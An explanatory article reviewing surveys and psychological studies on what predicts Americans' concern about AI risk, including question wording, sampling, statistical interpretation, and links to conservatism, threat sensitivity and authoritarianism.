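# Psychological and political predictors of concern about AI risk

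## What counts as concern about AI risk, and what it means to predict it

Concern about AI risk is how worried a person says they are about harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The harm may be immediate, such as a lost job or a scam call in a cloned voice, or remote, such as human extinction. Polling organisations have tracked this worry in the United States for years, and psychologists and political scientists have tested whether it is associated with conservatism, party, authoritarianism, feelings about other groups, education, use of AI, and a general dislike of risk. Most of the evidence is American, and it goes out of date quickly. In November 2021, 37% of American adults told the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly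 wary of AI*, put the share at 52% in June 2026.

Researchers say a trait predicts concern about AI risk when it is statistically associated with more or less concern. The trait need not cause the concern, and many of the associations in this field are weak. Judging a predictor requires knowing what the survey questions measured and how strong the association is.

### Four things that surveys run together

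Worry is a feeling, while perceived likelihood is a judgement about what will happen. AI aversion is low comfort or low trust when relying on AI for a task. Support for limits is a political preference. A person can have any combination of these. An engineer may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and not worry about it. A teacher may expect no catastrophe and still refuse to use a chatbot for marking. A voter with no strong feelings about AI may want the state to regulate it because the state regulates medicines and aircraft.

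In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the survey literature for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They similarly distinguished what people think about something from how they feel about it, and noted that feelings do not translate directly into action. They also found that the vast majority of survey questions on AI ask about beliefs and evaluations, so there is less direct evidence about worry than the number of polls suggests.

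Some surveys separate concern about AI from related judgments, such as how likely an outcome is or whether AI should be regulated. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. This is a judgment of likelihood, and some of the 71% may not mind. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of Americans, asked "How concerned or worried are you" about eight possible outcomes, then asked separately whether people supported the further development of AI and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has separate items on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it requires regulation.

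The word "concerned" is ambiguous. In the spring of 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 18% said very and 28% somewhat. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that respondents could read the question in at least three ways: as being about how likely this is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they are about it. In April 2023 it ran its own poll, which measured worry and likelihood separately. An estimated 72% of adults said they worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. On likelihood, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

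Support for limits was much more common than either. In the same poll, 51% backed a pause on some kinds of AI research and 70% wanted a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Since only 28% worried a fair amount or more, at least 42% of adults wanted a regulator without worrying much. People who worried more, or thought extinction more likely, were more inclined to back a pause, but neither was robustly linked to support for a regulator. Worry was most strongly associated with a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good, ahead of any belief about extinction or superhuman intelligence. A researcher who uses support for regulation as a proxy for worry will find different predictors than one who measures worry directly.

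### How the wording moves the answer

Pew's question measures concern about AI relative to excitement, not how concerned people are. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned, 9% said more excited, and 37% said equally both. Someone who is very worried and just as excited belongs in the "equally both" group, as does someone who barely has a view.

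In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern and excitement in separate questions. Its report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These shares total 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both. Pew's 52% is the share who are more concerned than excited, and the share who are concerned at all is much larger.

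Six months later Quinnipiac asked about the most serious harm: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The September release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% in the headline. Because the question says both "could" and "potentially", a person who puts the danger at one in a thousand can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". The 73% therefore doesn't measure how many people think extinction is likely, and it is weak evidence of how often they think about it. When the same respondents had to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI systems doing so.

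The 73% cannot be compared directly with the 72% who hardly worried in 2023, because the first question asked people to consider a particular catastrophe and the second asked about their daily lives. YouGov's 2023 question, on which 46% were very or somewhat concerned, is a closer match, and the rise from 46% to 73% may well include a real increase in fear of extinction. But Pew's measure of general unease, which uses the same question each time, was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Either fear for human survival grew while general unease did not, or part of the rise comes from differences in wording and sample.

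The answer options in a survey matter as much as the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data and noted that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. Three of the five surveys show this pattern, if one uses Quinnipiac's September repeat of its question. The Annenberg figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania.

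| Survey, 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact of AI on the U.S. over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53% | none | 34% |

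When a survey offers no middle answer, a third of Americans view AI positively. When it offers one, the positive share drops to 18% or 9%, so the people who choose the middle seem to include many who would otherwise lean favourable. The middle answer does not explain all the differences between surveys, though. Pew and Annenberg had almost the same share in the middle and still differ by 13 points on the negative side and 9 on the positive. "Excited" is a strong word, and plenty of people who expect a somewhat positive impact would not use it to describe themselves. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five of Roser's surveys, but the ratio ranges from about three to two to nearly six to one in the table alone. Anyone quoting the ratio should say which question produced it.

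How a pollster describes AI can also affect the answers. Early in 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, 41% more harm and 46% an equal amount. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question about two months later and got 48% for more good, 31% for more harm and 19% neutral. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered finer gradations of good and harm and recruited its respondents differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap the description explains. Pew's trend data also include a small change in wording. In 2021 Pew opened with a definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", wording it has since dropped.

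### Who answers

All five surveys in Roser's comparison used probability samples, which invite people at random. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, and Pew keeps a standing panel that it recruited mostly by writing to random addresses. Opt-in samples consist of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and for money. Roser left out opt-in polls and gives an example of why. In one such poll, a fifth of American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its random panel.

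Pollsters can reweight an opt-in sample to match the population on age, education or party, as Rethink Priorities did with its 2,444 respondents from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Reweighting corrects known imbalances, but it cannot correct for respondents who answer carelessly or are unusually comfortable with computers.

Much of the research on the psychology of AI concern uses opt-in samples, which are poor evidence for what share of a country is worried. They are better evidence for which traits go with worry, since a sample can include too many worried people and still correctly show that they are older or more religious than the rest. But if people who distrust technology avoid online panels, a study of technology use and worry will miss the people it most needs.

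People's answers also change over time. Annenberg asked the same people its question about the impact of AI twice, about four months apart, and their two answers correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Some of them had changed their minds, and others had no firm opinion. Either way, a single question is a noisy measure, and the noise weakens any correlation researchers look for between it and other variables.

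### One worry or many

It makes little sense to ask what predicts "concern" about AI if the people who fear for their jobs are not the same people who fear extinction. Researchers usually deal with this by asking several questions and averaging the answers. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) used a scale of four statements in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, an experiment on political campaigning by chatbot. They recruited 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain through Prolific, who rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The American averages were 5.10 for the claim that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, 4.83 for the risk of losing control over our lives, 5.21 for AI in the military leading to unintended escalation, and 5.48 for the claim that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

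The four subjects have little in common, but people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items and normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.82 in the American sample and 0.81 in the British one. For four items, 0.82 implies an average correlation of roughly 0.53 between items, so the answers reflect something general but also a good deal that is specific to each fear. Because the statements are claims about the world ("is likely to", "could pose"), agreeing with them is closer to perceived likelihood than to worry. The extinction statement probably ranks highest because "unchecked" and "could" make it so easy to accept.

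Rafe and two colleagues at Texas State University came at the question from the other side and looked for types of people. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, took the answers of 5,255 adults on Pew's random panel in August 2024. Six of their nine questions asked how concerned people were about a particular harm: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection, and job loss. The other three covered the balance of excitement and concern, trust in AI for important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. Their method, latent class analysis, starts from the assumption that everyone belongs to one of K hidden groups, each with its own typical answers:

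P(a person's answers) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ P(answer to question j | group k)

Here πₖ is the share of the population in group k. A computer searches for the shares and answer probabilities that make the observed answers as likely as possible. The product sign reflects a strong assumption that, within a group, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another.

Rafe and colleagues settled on four groups. People in "Extreme Alarm" (29.1% of adults) mostly chose "extremely concerned" for all six harms. "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%) tended to choose "very concerned", and "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) "somewhat concerned". The "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%) gave more varied answers, about half of them at the low end, and were the most likely to be more excited than concerned. The researchers conclude that Americans fall into qualitatively distinct groups rather than along a single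 line from low to high concern.

Their own results support a single continuous scale of concern at least as well as they support distinct groups. The four groups are extremely, very, somewhat and not much concerned, and no group is very worried about jobs but calm about privacy. Choosing four groups was also a judgement call. The standard index of fit kept improving up to seven groups, the largest number they tried, but they stopped at four because the gains were shrinking and a fifth group would have held only 1.5% of the sample. The model also assumes that answers to different questions are independent within each group, and this assumption failed for 26 of 36 pairs of questions. They attribute the failures to questions sharing an answer format, which is plausible, but dividing a continuous scale into four groups would also be expected to produce them.

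The six worries were more strongly associated with one another than with distrust of AI or views on regulation. On Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, the links among the worries ranged from 0.33 to 0.45. Their links to distrust ranged from 0.13 to 0.18, and their links to views on regulation from 0.09 to 0.17. Differences in answer format explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

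### Coefficients, controls and explained variance

The simplest measure of a link between a trait and concern is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line link. Squaring r gives the variance explained, R², which is the share of the differences in people's concern that the trait accounts for. If the correlation is 0.2, which is respectable in this field, the trait accounts for 4% of those differences.

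We can also convert r into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who is higher on the trait is also more worried. If trait and worry both follow a normal distribution, this chance is 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.2 it is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Chance that the person higher on the trait is the more worried |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
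| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

A trait that is only weakly correlated with concern can still produce what looks like a large difference between groups. Suppose 52% of a country counts as concerned, and a trait correlates with the underlying worry at 0.2. Among people one standard deviation above the average on the trait (higher than about five in six people), about 60% will be concerned, compared with 44% of those one standard deviation below it. That 16-point gap would look large in a headline, but knowing one person's score on the trait would barely help in guessing whether that person is concerned.

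Traits come in bundles, so researchers use regression, which estimates several links at once:

concern = β₁ × trait₁ + β₂ × trait₂ + … + everything else

If every variable is in standard deviations, each β is a standardised coefficient. A β of 0.2 means that, among people who are alike on the other traits in the equation (the control variables), those one standard deviation higher on that trait are on average 0.2 standard deviations more concerned. Control variables help avoid attributing to one trait a difference that is due to another. If older people are both more religious and more worried, for example, religion may look like a predictor until age is added to the equation. But when two traits overlap heavily, including both may make each look like a poor predictor, even though the pair together predicts concern.

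Measurement error also makes concern look less predictable than it is. An observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If we take Annenberg's 0.64 as the reliability of a single question, the multiplier is 0.8, and a true correlation of 0.25 will appear as 0.20.

A mediation claim links a trait to a belief and that belief to concern. Suppose conservatism has a coefficient of 0.3 on the belief that AI threatens traditional ways of life, and that belief has a coefficient of 0.4 on concern, with conservatism held constant. The indirect link is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which researchers add to any remaining direct link to get the total. This calculation cannot show whether the belief leads to concern or concern leads to the belief. People who are already anxious about AI may adopt the belief to make sense of their anxiety, and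 a survey that measured everything at one time would still give the same 0.12.

### One regression in full

*Study Report*, by Travis M., gives the results of a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 through Positly, its own recruitment platform. Participants rated 16 possible concerns, from deepfakes and scams to superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems themselves, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Half of the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half saw a longer description with examples.

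Here too, people who were more concerned about one risk tended to be more concerned about the others. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a factor analysis, a method for reducing many answers to a few underlying dimensions, found one dominant dimension that accounted for about half the variance. That justified averaging the 16 ratings into one score per person, which is far steadier than the answer to any single question. Some of the correlation may come from habits of answering, since some people tend to choose high ratings whatever the question. The median score was 2.63, between "somewhat" and "moderately" concerned.

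Travis M. then regressed the score on 12 traits: age, gender, education, knowledge of AI, class, income, urban or rural home, religiosity, spirituality, and general, fiscal and social conservatism. Together they explained 8% of the variance. That figure slightly overstates their explanatory power, because 12 columns of random numbers would explain about 3% in a sample of this size. Only two traits had effects that were both statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce a link so strong, and big enough to mention. Women were more concerned than men (β = 0.25, p = 0.008), and concern rose with spirituality (β = 0.12, p = 0.003).

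The coefficient of 0.25, with its p-value of 0.008, may not be comparable with coefficients from other studies. In a sample of 403, a standardised coefficient of that size would have a p-value far below 0.008. The two figures fit much better if the coefficient is measured in points on the 0-to-4 scale, which would mean that women scored about a quarter of a point higher than otherwise similar men. Many reports give β without stating its unit.

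No political rating predicted overall concern, and Travis M. concluded that the issue "has not been politicized. Yet." That is believable for October 2025, because Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* put concern in the two parties at 50% and 51% that June, before they moved apart in 2026. The regression alone is weaker support than it looks. It included three overlapping measures of conservatism, each controlling for the other two, which can easily make all three appear unrelated to concern. With 403 people, the study would also miss a true correlation of 0.1 about half the time. It can rule out only a strong link between ideology and overall concern.

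Knowledge of AI made no difference either, but only one of the 403 people in the sample reported having none, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of being uninformed. By comparison, 19% of adults in Quinnipiac's random sample of March 2026 said they knew hardly anything about AI.

The clearest evidence that people worry more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives came from two matching questions at the start, one about each. For society, 55% of participants chose one of the top two levels of concern, compared with 35% for their own lives. Overall, 43% reported more concern for society than for themselves, and 2.4% reported the reverse. Quinnipiac similarly found that 70% of Americans expect fewer job opportunities, while only 30% of workers are concerned about their own job becoming obsolete. Those two figures are less comparable, because the first measures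 what all adults expect and the second measures what workers worry about.

Averaging the 16 concerns also hid some political differences. More conservative participants were less concerned about AI increasing inequality (r = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = −0.16). Because 16 concerns and 12 traits make nearly 200 pairings, the weaker correlation could be due to chance, but the one for inequality almost certainly is not. If most items had been about inequality and discrimination, the progressives among the same 403 participants would have scored as more worried about AI than the conservatives.

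## Conservatism and sensitivity to threat

Travis M.'s October 2025 survey found no link between conservatism and overall concern about AI. In 2021, two marketing researchers, Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward, published evidence that conservatives were warier of AI than liberals. They explained this difference with a long-standing theory about why people are conservative.

### The uncertainty-threat model

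Most researchers in this area measure conservatism by asking respondents to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and many ask separately about social issues, such as abortion, and economic issues, such as taxes. Others add up respondents' answers to questions about a range of policies.

The psychologist John Jost and his collaborators argue that conservatism has two core attitudes, resistance to change and acceptance of inequality, and that both help people cope with a world that seems dangerous or unpredictable. Familiar institutions are predictable and powerful leaders promise protection, so people with a strong need for certainty and safety should find conservative ideas more comforting than liberal ones. Jost, Napier and colleagues (2007) tested this uncertainty-threat model in three studies, reported in *Are needs to manage uncertainty and threat associated with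 political conservatism*. They found that avoiding uncertainty (needing order, for example, or disliking ambiguity) and managing threat (fearing death, or seeing the world as dangerous) contributed independently to conservatism. They found no support for the rival idea that the same needs push people towards both political extremes.

Applied to AI, the model suggests a short argument:

1. Conservatives are more sensitive to threat than liberals.
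2. AI looks threatening.
3. So conservatives fear AI more than liberals do.

Jost's model explains how feeling threatened makes people conservative, but it doesn't follow that conservatives will react more strongly to every new danger. For the model to imply that conservatives worry more about AI, their sensitivity to threat would have to be general, or at least extend to the kind of danger people see in AI.

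Even if threat sensitivity does link conservatism to concern about AI, the predicted link is small. If conservatism correlates with threat sensitivity at 0.2, threat sensitivity correlates with concern about AI at 0.3, and nothing else connects conservatism to concern, the two would correlate at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Of two people picked at random, the more conservative one would be more worried about AI 52% of the time. A survey would need about 2,200 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

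### Castelo and Ward's five studies

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, measured comfort with AI and trust in it, so they studied aversion to AI, not worry about it. All their samples were opt-in, with the first three recruited from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the last two from Prolific.

In Study 1, 400 people read a short text about AI. It included warnings that AI could put many people out of work and that it might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt them. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it is to rely on AI for medical tasks, for driving and in general, and how comfortable they would be with each. The table gives the standardised coefficients for social conservatism, controlling for age, gender, income and education.

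| Use of AI | Perceived risk | Comfort | Link with comfort by way of perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 0.22 | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| Medical diagnosis and treatment | 0.14 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| AI in general | 0.08 (not significant) | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |

Social conservatives saw more risk in driverless cars and medical AI. For AI in general, the coefficient was 0.08 (p = 0.11, 95% confidence interval about −0.02 to 0.18), which is compatible with either no link or a modest one.

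This rating comes closest to measuring concern about AI risk as a whole. A person can distrust driverless cars because cars kill people and still have no view on whether AI will cause mass unemployment or escape human control. Citing Study 1 as evidence that conservatives worry more about AI risk means generalising from two applications.

Castelo and Ward suspect that the general question weakened the link by making participants think of trivial uses, such as music recommendations and smart thermostats. They may be right, but the participants had just read about lost jobs and machines that hurt people, and the only trivial uses in the text were chess and a television quiz. If the prospect of catastrophe divided conservatives from liberals, this study had a good chance of showing it.

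Conservatives were still less comfortable with AI in general, and perceived risk explains little of that difference. Another possible explanation is dislike of the companies that make AI, such as Google and Facebook, which critics often accuse of hostility to conservative views. Castelo and Ward say they cannot rule out this explanation.

Perceived risk accounted statistically for about four-fifths of the link between conservatism and discomfort with driverless cars. A mediation analysis of a one-time survey can't show that perceived risk causes the discomfort. The ratings of risk and comfort also measured nearly the same thing, with a coefficient of −0.76 between them when conservatism was held constant. Castelo and Ward acknowledge that their model is one of several that would fit the data.

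In one check, they replaced social conservatism with fiscal conservatism and got the same pattern, which also fits poorly with the theory. Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues (2025) reviewed several meta-analyses in *A critical evaluation and research agenda for the study of psychological dispositions* and concluded that the relevant psychological traits are more strongly associated with social conservatism than with economic conservatism. If threat sensitivity were behind the aversion to AI, fiscal conservatism should have been the weaker predictor. Perhaps the two kinds of conservatism overlapped too much in this sample to tell apart.

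### Consequential and trivial tasks

If perceived risk drives conservatives' aversion to AI, they shouldn't mind AI doing tasks that hardly matter. To test this in Study 2, Castelo and Ward had 221 people rate how consequential 27 tasks were. Diagnosing disease ranked highest and evaluating jokes lowest. Another 417 people then rated how much they would trust AI with each task.

Social conservatism was associated with lower trust on consequential tasks (β = −0.04, p < 0.001) but not on inconsequential ones (β = −0.01, p = 0.31). The difference is in the predicted direction but tiny, since a coefficient of −0.04 accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance. The p-value is probably too small, because the regression appears to treat 11,259 ratings from only 417 people as independent. The study also defined consequential tasks broadly, including 21 of the 27 tasks, among them recommending a gift.

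In a better test, Study 3, Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to consider either a driverless car or music recommendations, this time without mentioning any dangers of AI. Conservatism predicted higher perceived risk for the car (β = 0.27) but not for the music (β = 0.04). The result for cars therefore doesn't depend on reminding people what could go wrong, and random assignment makes it fairly clear that the task affects how strongly conservatism predicts perceived risk. It doesn't show why conservatives see more risk in the car. The music result may also be partly a floor effect, because people rated the risk of music recommendations at 21 out of 100 on average, compared with 64 for the car, which leaves less room for any trait to make a difference.

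Coefficients of 0.22 and 0.27 are larger than the uncertainty-threat model can easily explain. If conservatism correlates with threat sensitivity at 0.2, it would correlate with views of driverless cars at only 0.2 even if threat sensitivity completely determined those views. Something more specific to cars is probably also involved.

### Moral reframing

The last two studies tested moral reframing, or arguing for something in terms of the audience's moral values. In Study 4, 400 Americans read one of two arguments for using AI in healthcare. One was that AI would mean fewer infected and diseased people, which appealed to purity, a value researchers associate with conservatives. The other was that AI would make access to good care more equal, which appealed to fairness.

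Among people who read the fairness argument, conservatives supported healthcare AI less than liberals did. Among those who read the purity argument, conservatism did not predict support. The gap closed because liberals responded less favorably to the purity argument, so the result does not show that reframing won over conservatives. Liberals' average support was 7.90 after the fairness argument and 7.07 after the purity argument. Conservatives' average support was 6.51 after fairness and 6.76 after purity, a difference well within chance.

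That comparison involved only 54 conservatives. For Study 5, Castelo and Ward recruited 200 self-identified conservatives and wrote a new text that appealed to purity, tradition and loyalty. Average support was 6.23 among those who read it and 6.26 among those who read a text about fairness and care. Perceived risk and trust did not differ either. A sample of this size could miss a small effect, though not a large one. Castelo and Ward suggest that the arguments might work better coming from trusted conservatives than from university researchers in an online survey.

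### Are conservatives more sensitive to threat?

Castelo and Ward took conservatives' sensitivity to threat as established and cited evidence from physiology and brain scans. Much of the physiological research grew out of one small experiment. In 2008 Oxley and colleagues showed 46 people in Nebraska frightening pictures, such as a spider on someone's face, and measured their skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. The more conservative participants reacted more strongly.

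Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues (2020), in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, repeated the experiment with 202 people recruited in Philadelphia, using the original pictures, which the original researchers supplied. They preregistered the study, committing to a method and analysis in advance. They found no evidence that people who reacted more strongly were more conservative. Looser versions of the test with 352 Americans and 81 Dutch participants didn't support the original finding either.

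In *Physiology and political beliefs*, Peterson, Smith and Hibbing (2016) defended the physiological research against an earlier failure to replicate it. They objected that the participants in that study showed little negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. The objection is fair in principle, since researchers can't tell who is more easily disturbed by using pictures that disturb nobody, but it is harder to make against Bakker and colleagues, who used the original pictures.

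A better reply is that skin conductance was the wrong measure. Osmundsen, Hendry and colleagues (2022), in *The psychophysiology of political ideology*, ran two large replications in Denmark and the United States and reanalysed the published studies. The team included Kevin Smith, who co-authored the 2008 experiment. According to the summary published with their data, skin conductance reflects shifts of attention and is unrelated to ideology, but people's own reports of how they felt about threatening images are related to it. The British Psychological Society reports that this link was significant only for the two measures closest to social conservatism.

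This reply keeps the claim that conservatives feel more threatened but drops the claim that their bodies react more strongly. Arceneaux and colleagues report that John Hibbing, another of the original authors, conceded more in 2023, writing that the failed replications raise questions about whether people on the right are more fearful in general.

There is much more evidence from self-reports. *The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017) combined 134 samples, totaling about 370,000 participants. Seeing the world as threatening correlated with conservatism at between 0.12 and 0.31, depending on which studies were included and how they were weighted. Leaving out the very largest surveys and correcting for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature gave a correlation of 0.18. Fear of death, which is central to some versions of the theory, had no reliable link with conservatism.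 *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?* (Dong, Lucifora and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of 19 studies supported a link between conservatism and threat sensitivity. This count is weak evidence, because it gives a study of 46 people the same weight as a study of several hundred.

Conservatives don't seem to behave as if they were more sensitive to threat than liberals. Two small studies of undergraduates found that conservatives were slower to approach unfamiliar objects in a computer game and paid more attention to angry images. Arceneaux and colleagues describe a later attempt to replicate both studies with 4,689 people in four samples. It found no difference between liberals and conservatives on either task.

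Some self-report questionnaires meant to measure personality also contain political content, which guarantees a correlation with ideology. Some studies that follow the same people over time also suggest that ideology shapes how people describe their personality about as much as personality shapes ideology.

The modest claim that survives is that socially conservative people tend to report feeling somewhat more threatened. That could be enough to help predict their answers to surveys about AI, since concern about AI is also self-reported, but it depends on what they feel threatened by.

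### Which threats?

Conservatives do not seem to be more sensitive than liberals to every kind of threat. Jost and colleagues looked at a survey in which 1,287 Americans rated their fear of 73 things, and found that ideology was related to only 12 of these fears. Conservatives were more afraid of seven of the things, including terrorist attacks, illegal immigration, gun control, government surveillance and drone use inside the country. Liberals were more afraid of five, including climate change, pollution and police brutality. Jost and colleagues wondered whether conservatives would still fear drones and surveillance under a conservative government.

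International data show a similar split. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, analysed answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. People who felt threatened by violence tended to be more right-wing on cultural questions, while people who felt threatened economically tended to be more left-wing on economic ones, though there were exceptions and the links varied by country. Crawford (2017) had already concluded from earlier studies that the theory linking threat to conservatism has the best support when the threat is physical harm and the conservatism is social.

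AI is hard to classify as one kind of threat. A terrorist who uses AI to build a weapon is a malicious physical threat, while losing a job to AI is an economic one. An AI system that causes a disaster nobody intended resembles climate change in some ways and a hostile attacker in others. On this evidence, conservatives should be more worried in surveys that are mostly about crime and terrorism, and liberals in surveys that are mostly about inequality. Travis M. found the second pattern among his 403 participants. The argument that conservatives fear AI more relies on treating AI as a single threat, but people's answers may depend on which threat the question brings to mind.

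### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Castelo and Ward's studies, and newer related research has produced mixed results. *Swipe right* (2026) reports that conservatives find AI recommendations more appealing than liberals do. It suggests this is because people expect AI to recommend more of what they have liked before, which suits those who value consistency. The effect weakened when people realised that the AI didn't know their past preferences. The recommendations were for things like films, music and recipes (Dolan, 2025, *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds*).

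This is consistent with Castelo and Ward's results for cars and medicine, since they too found no aversion among conservatives when the stakes were low. But it shows that a preference for the familiar, which is a reason to resist new things under the uncertainty-threat model, can also make AI more attractive.

Ideology also seems to matter little for what people want governments to do about AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, respondents chose between different packages of AI regulation. Left-right ideology did not strongly predict their choices on any of the three features tested. However, people who saw AI as a high risk favoured safety over innovation by a much larger margin than people who saw it as a low risk. The study is only indirect evidence about ideology and worry, because the choices measured policy preferences.

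A comparison of the United States and Canada is even harder to reconcile with a fixed conservative psychology. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* examines people who think of new technology mainly as a replacement for workers. They were more likely to have voted Republican in the United States, but in Canada they were more likely to have voted for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party with close ties to trade unions. If the belief came mostly from a conservative temperament, the people who held it should have been more likely to vote for the right in both countries.

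The American pattern has not been stable either, and by 2026 liberals and Democrats had become more worried than conservatives and Republicans. Threat sensitivity is supposed to be a lasting trait, so it cannot by itself explain a reversal that took about three years.

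## Authoritarianism and social dominance

American conservatives may disagree about AI surveillance because some want the police to have every tool that might catch a criminal, while others want the government to leave people alone. If a survey records only that people are conservative, these opposing views on AI cameras will cancel out. Psychologists therefore often use separate questionnaires for right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO).

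### What the questionnaires measure

*The Dark Side of Ideology* divides right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) into submission to established authorities, aggression towards people who break the rules, and attachment to conventional norms. One item, which appears in *The Relationship between the Brexit Vote and Individual Predictors of Prejudice*, reads "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." People who agree with another item want "a good stiff dose of law and order" instead of more civil rights. Respondents rate their agreement with each item, usually from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings.

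Social dominance orientation (SDO) is a preference for some social groups to rank above others. The *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of the Prejudice Against Immigrants Scale (PAIS)* gives the SDO items "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups" and "Some groups of people are just more worthy than others".

The two attitudes are thought to come from different views of the world. According to the dual-process model, which *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* summarises, people high in RWA tend to see the world as dangerous and want security and control, while people high in SDO tend to see it as a competitive jungle and want their side to win.

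Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO) are distinct from conservatism, although RWA overlaps most with social conservatism and SDO with economic conservatism. A person can oppose abortion and high taxes, for example, but distrust the police. RWA describes a person rather than the government they live under, so a dissident in a dictatorship may score very low and a voter in a stable democracy very high.

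Researchers first treated right-wing authoritarianism as a personality trait, but many now treat it as a set of social attitudes, which makes it a weaker explanation of other attitudes. If people who want more law and order also want more police cameras, both attitudes may be parts of one political outlook, rather than the first causing the second.

### Two opposed predictions

Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) could plausibly predict either more or less concern about AI. People high in RWA value convention and see the world as dangerous. AI is new, it may disrupt work and family life, and it gives answers that no recognised authority has approved. On this reasoning, they should worry more about AI than other people do.

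But AI can also recognise faces in a crowd, flag suspicious behaviour and help the state find offenders. People high in RWA, who want order and punishment, should welcome that. People low in RWA would then have the most reason to worry, because they might fear the police more than criminals.

Social dominance orientation (SDO) could also either raise or lower concern about AI. People who don't mind inequality should care less if AI harms disadvantaged groups. But they might object to AI if they expected it to reduce the differences between groups, for example by giving everyone access to expert help.

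### Support for AI surveillance

Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022), in *'AI Takeover… doesn’t sound that bad!'*, tested whether authoritarianism was related to attitudes towards several uses of AI in a German online sample of 1,027 people. They used a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together, to link authoritarianism to general attitudes towards technology and AI, and those attitudes to views of particular uses. The total effect of authoritarianism on these views is the sum of its direct link to them and its indirect links through general attitudes, and it is no better evidence of causation than the links themselves.

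Authoritarianism was associated with both positive and negative attitudes toward technology. Its total effect on attitudes was small and positive for autonomous vehicles and not significant for robots. Authoritarianism was strongly associated with favourable attitudes toward surveillance.

The result for robots could reflect mixed feelings among authoritarians rather than indifference. Suppose authoritarianism had a coefficient of 0.3 on both positive and negative attitudes to technology, and these had coefficients of 0.4 and −0.4 on attitudes to robots. The two indirect effects would be 0.12 and −0.12, so their sum would be zero, just as it would be if authoritarians were indifferent.

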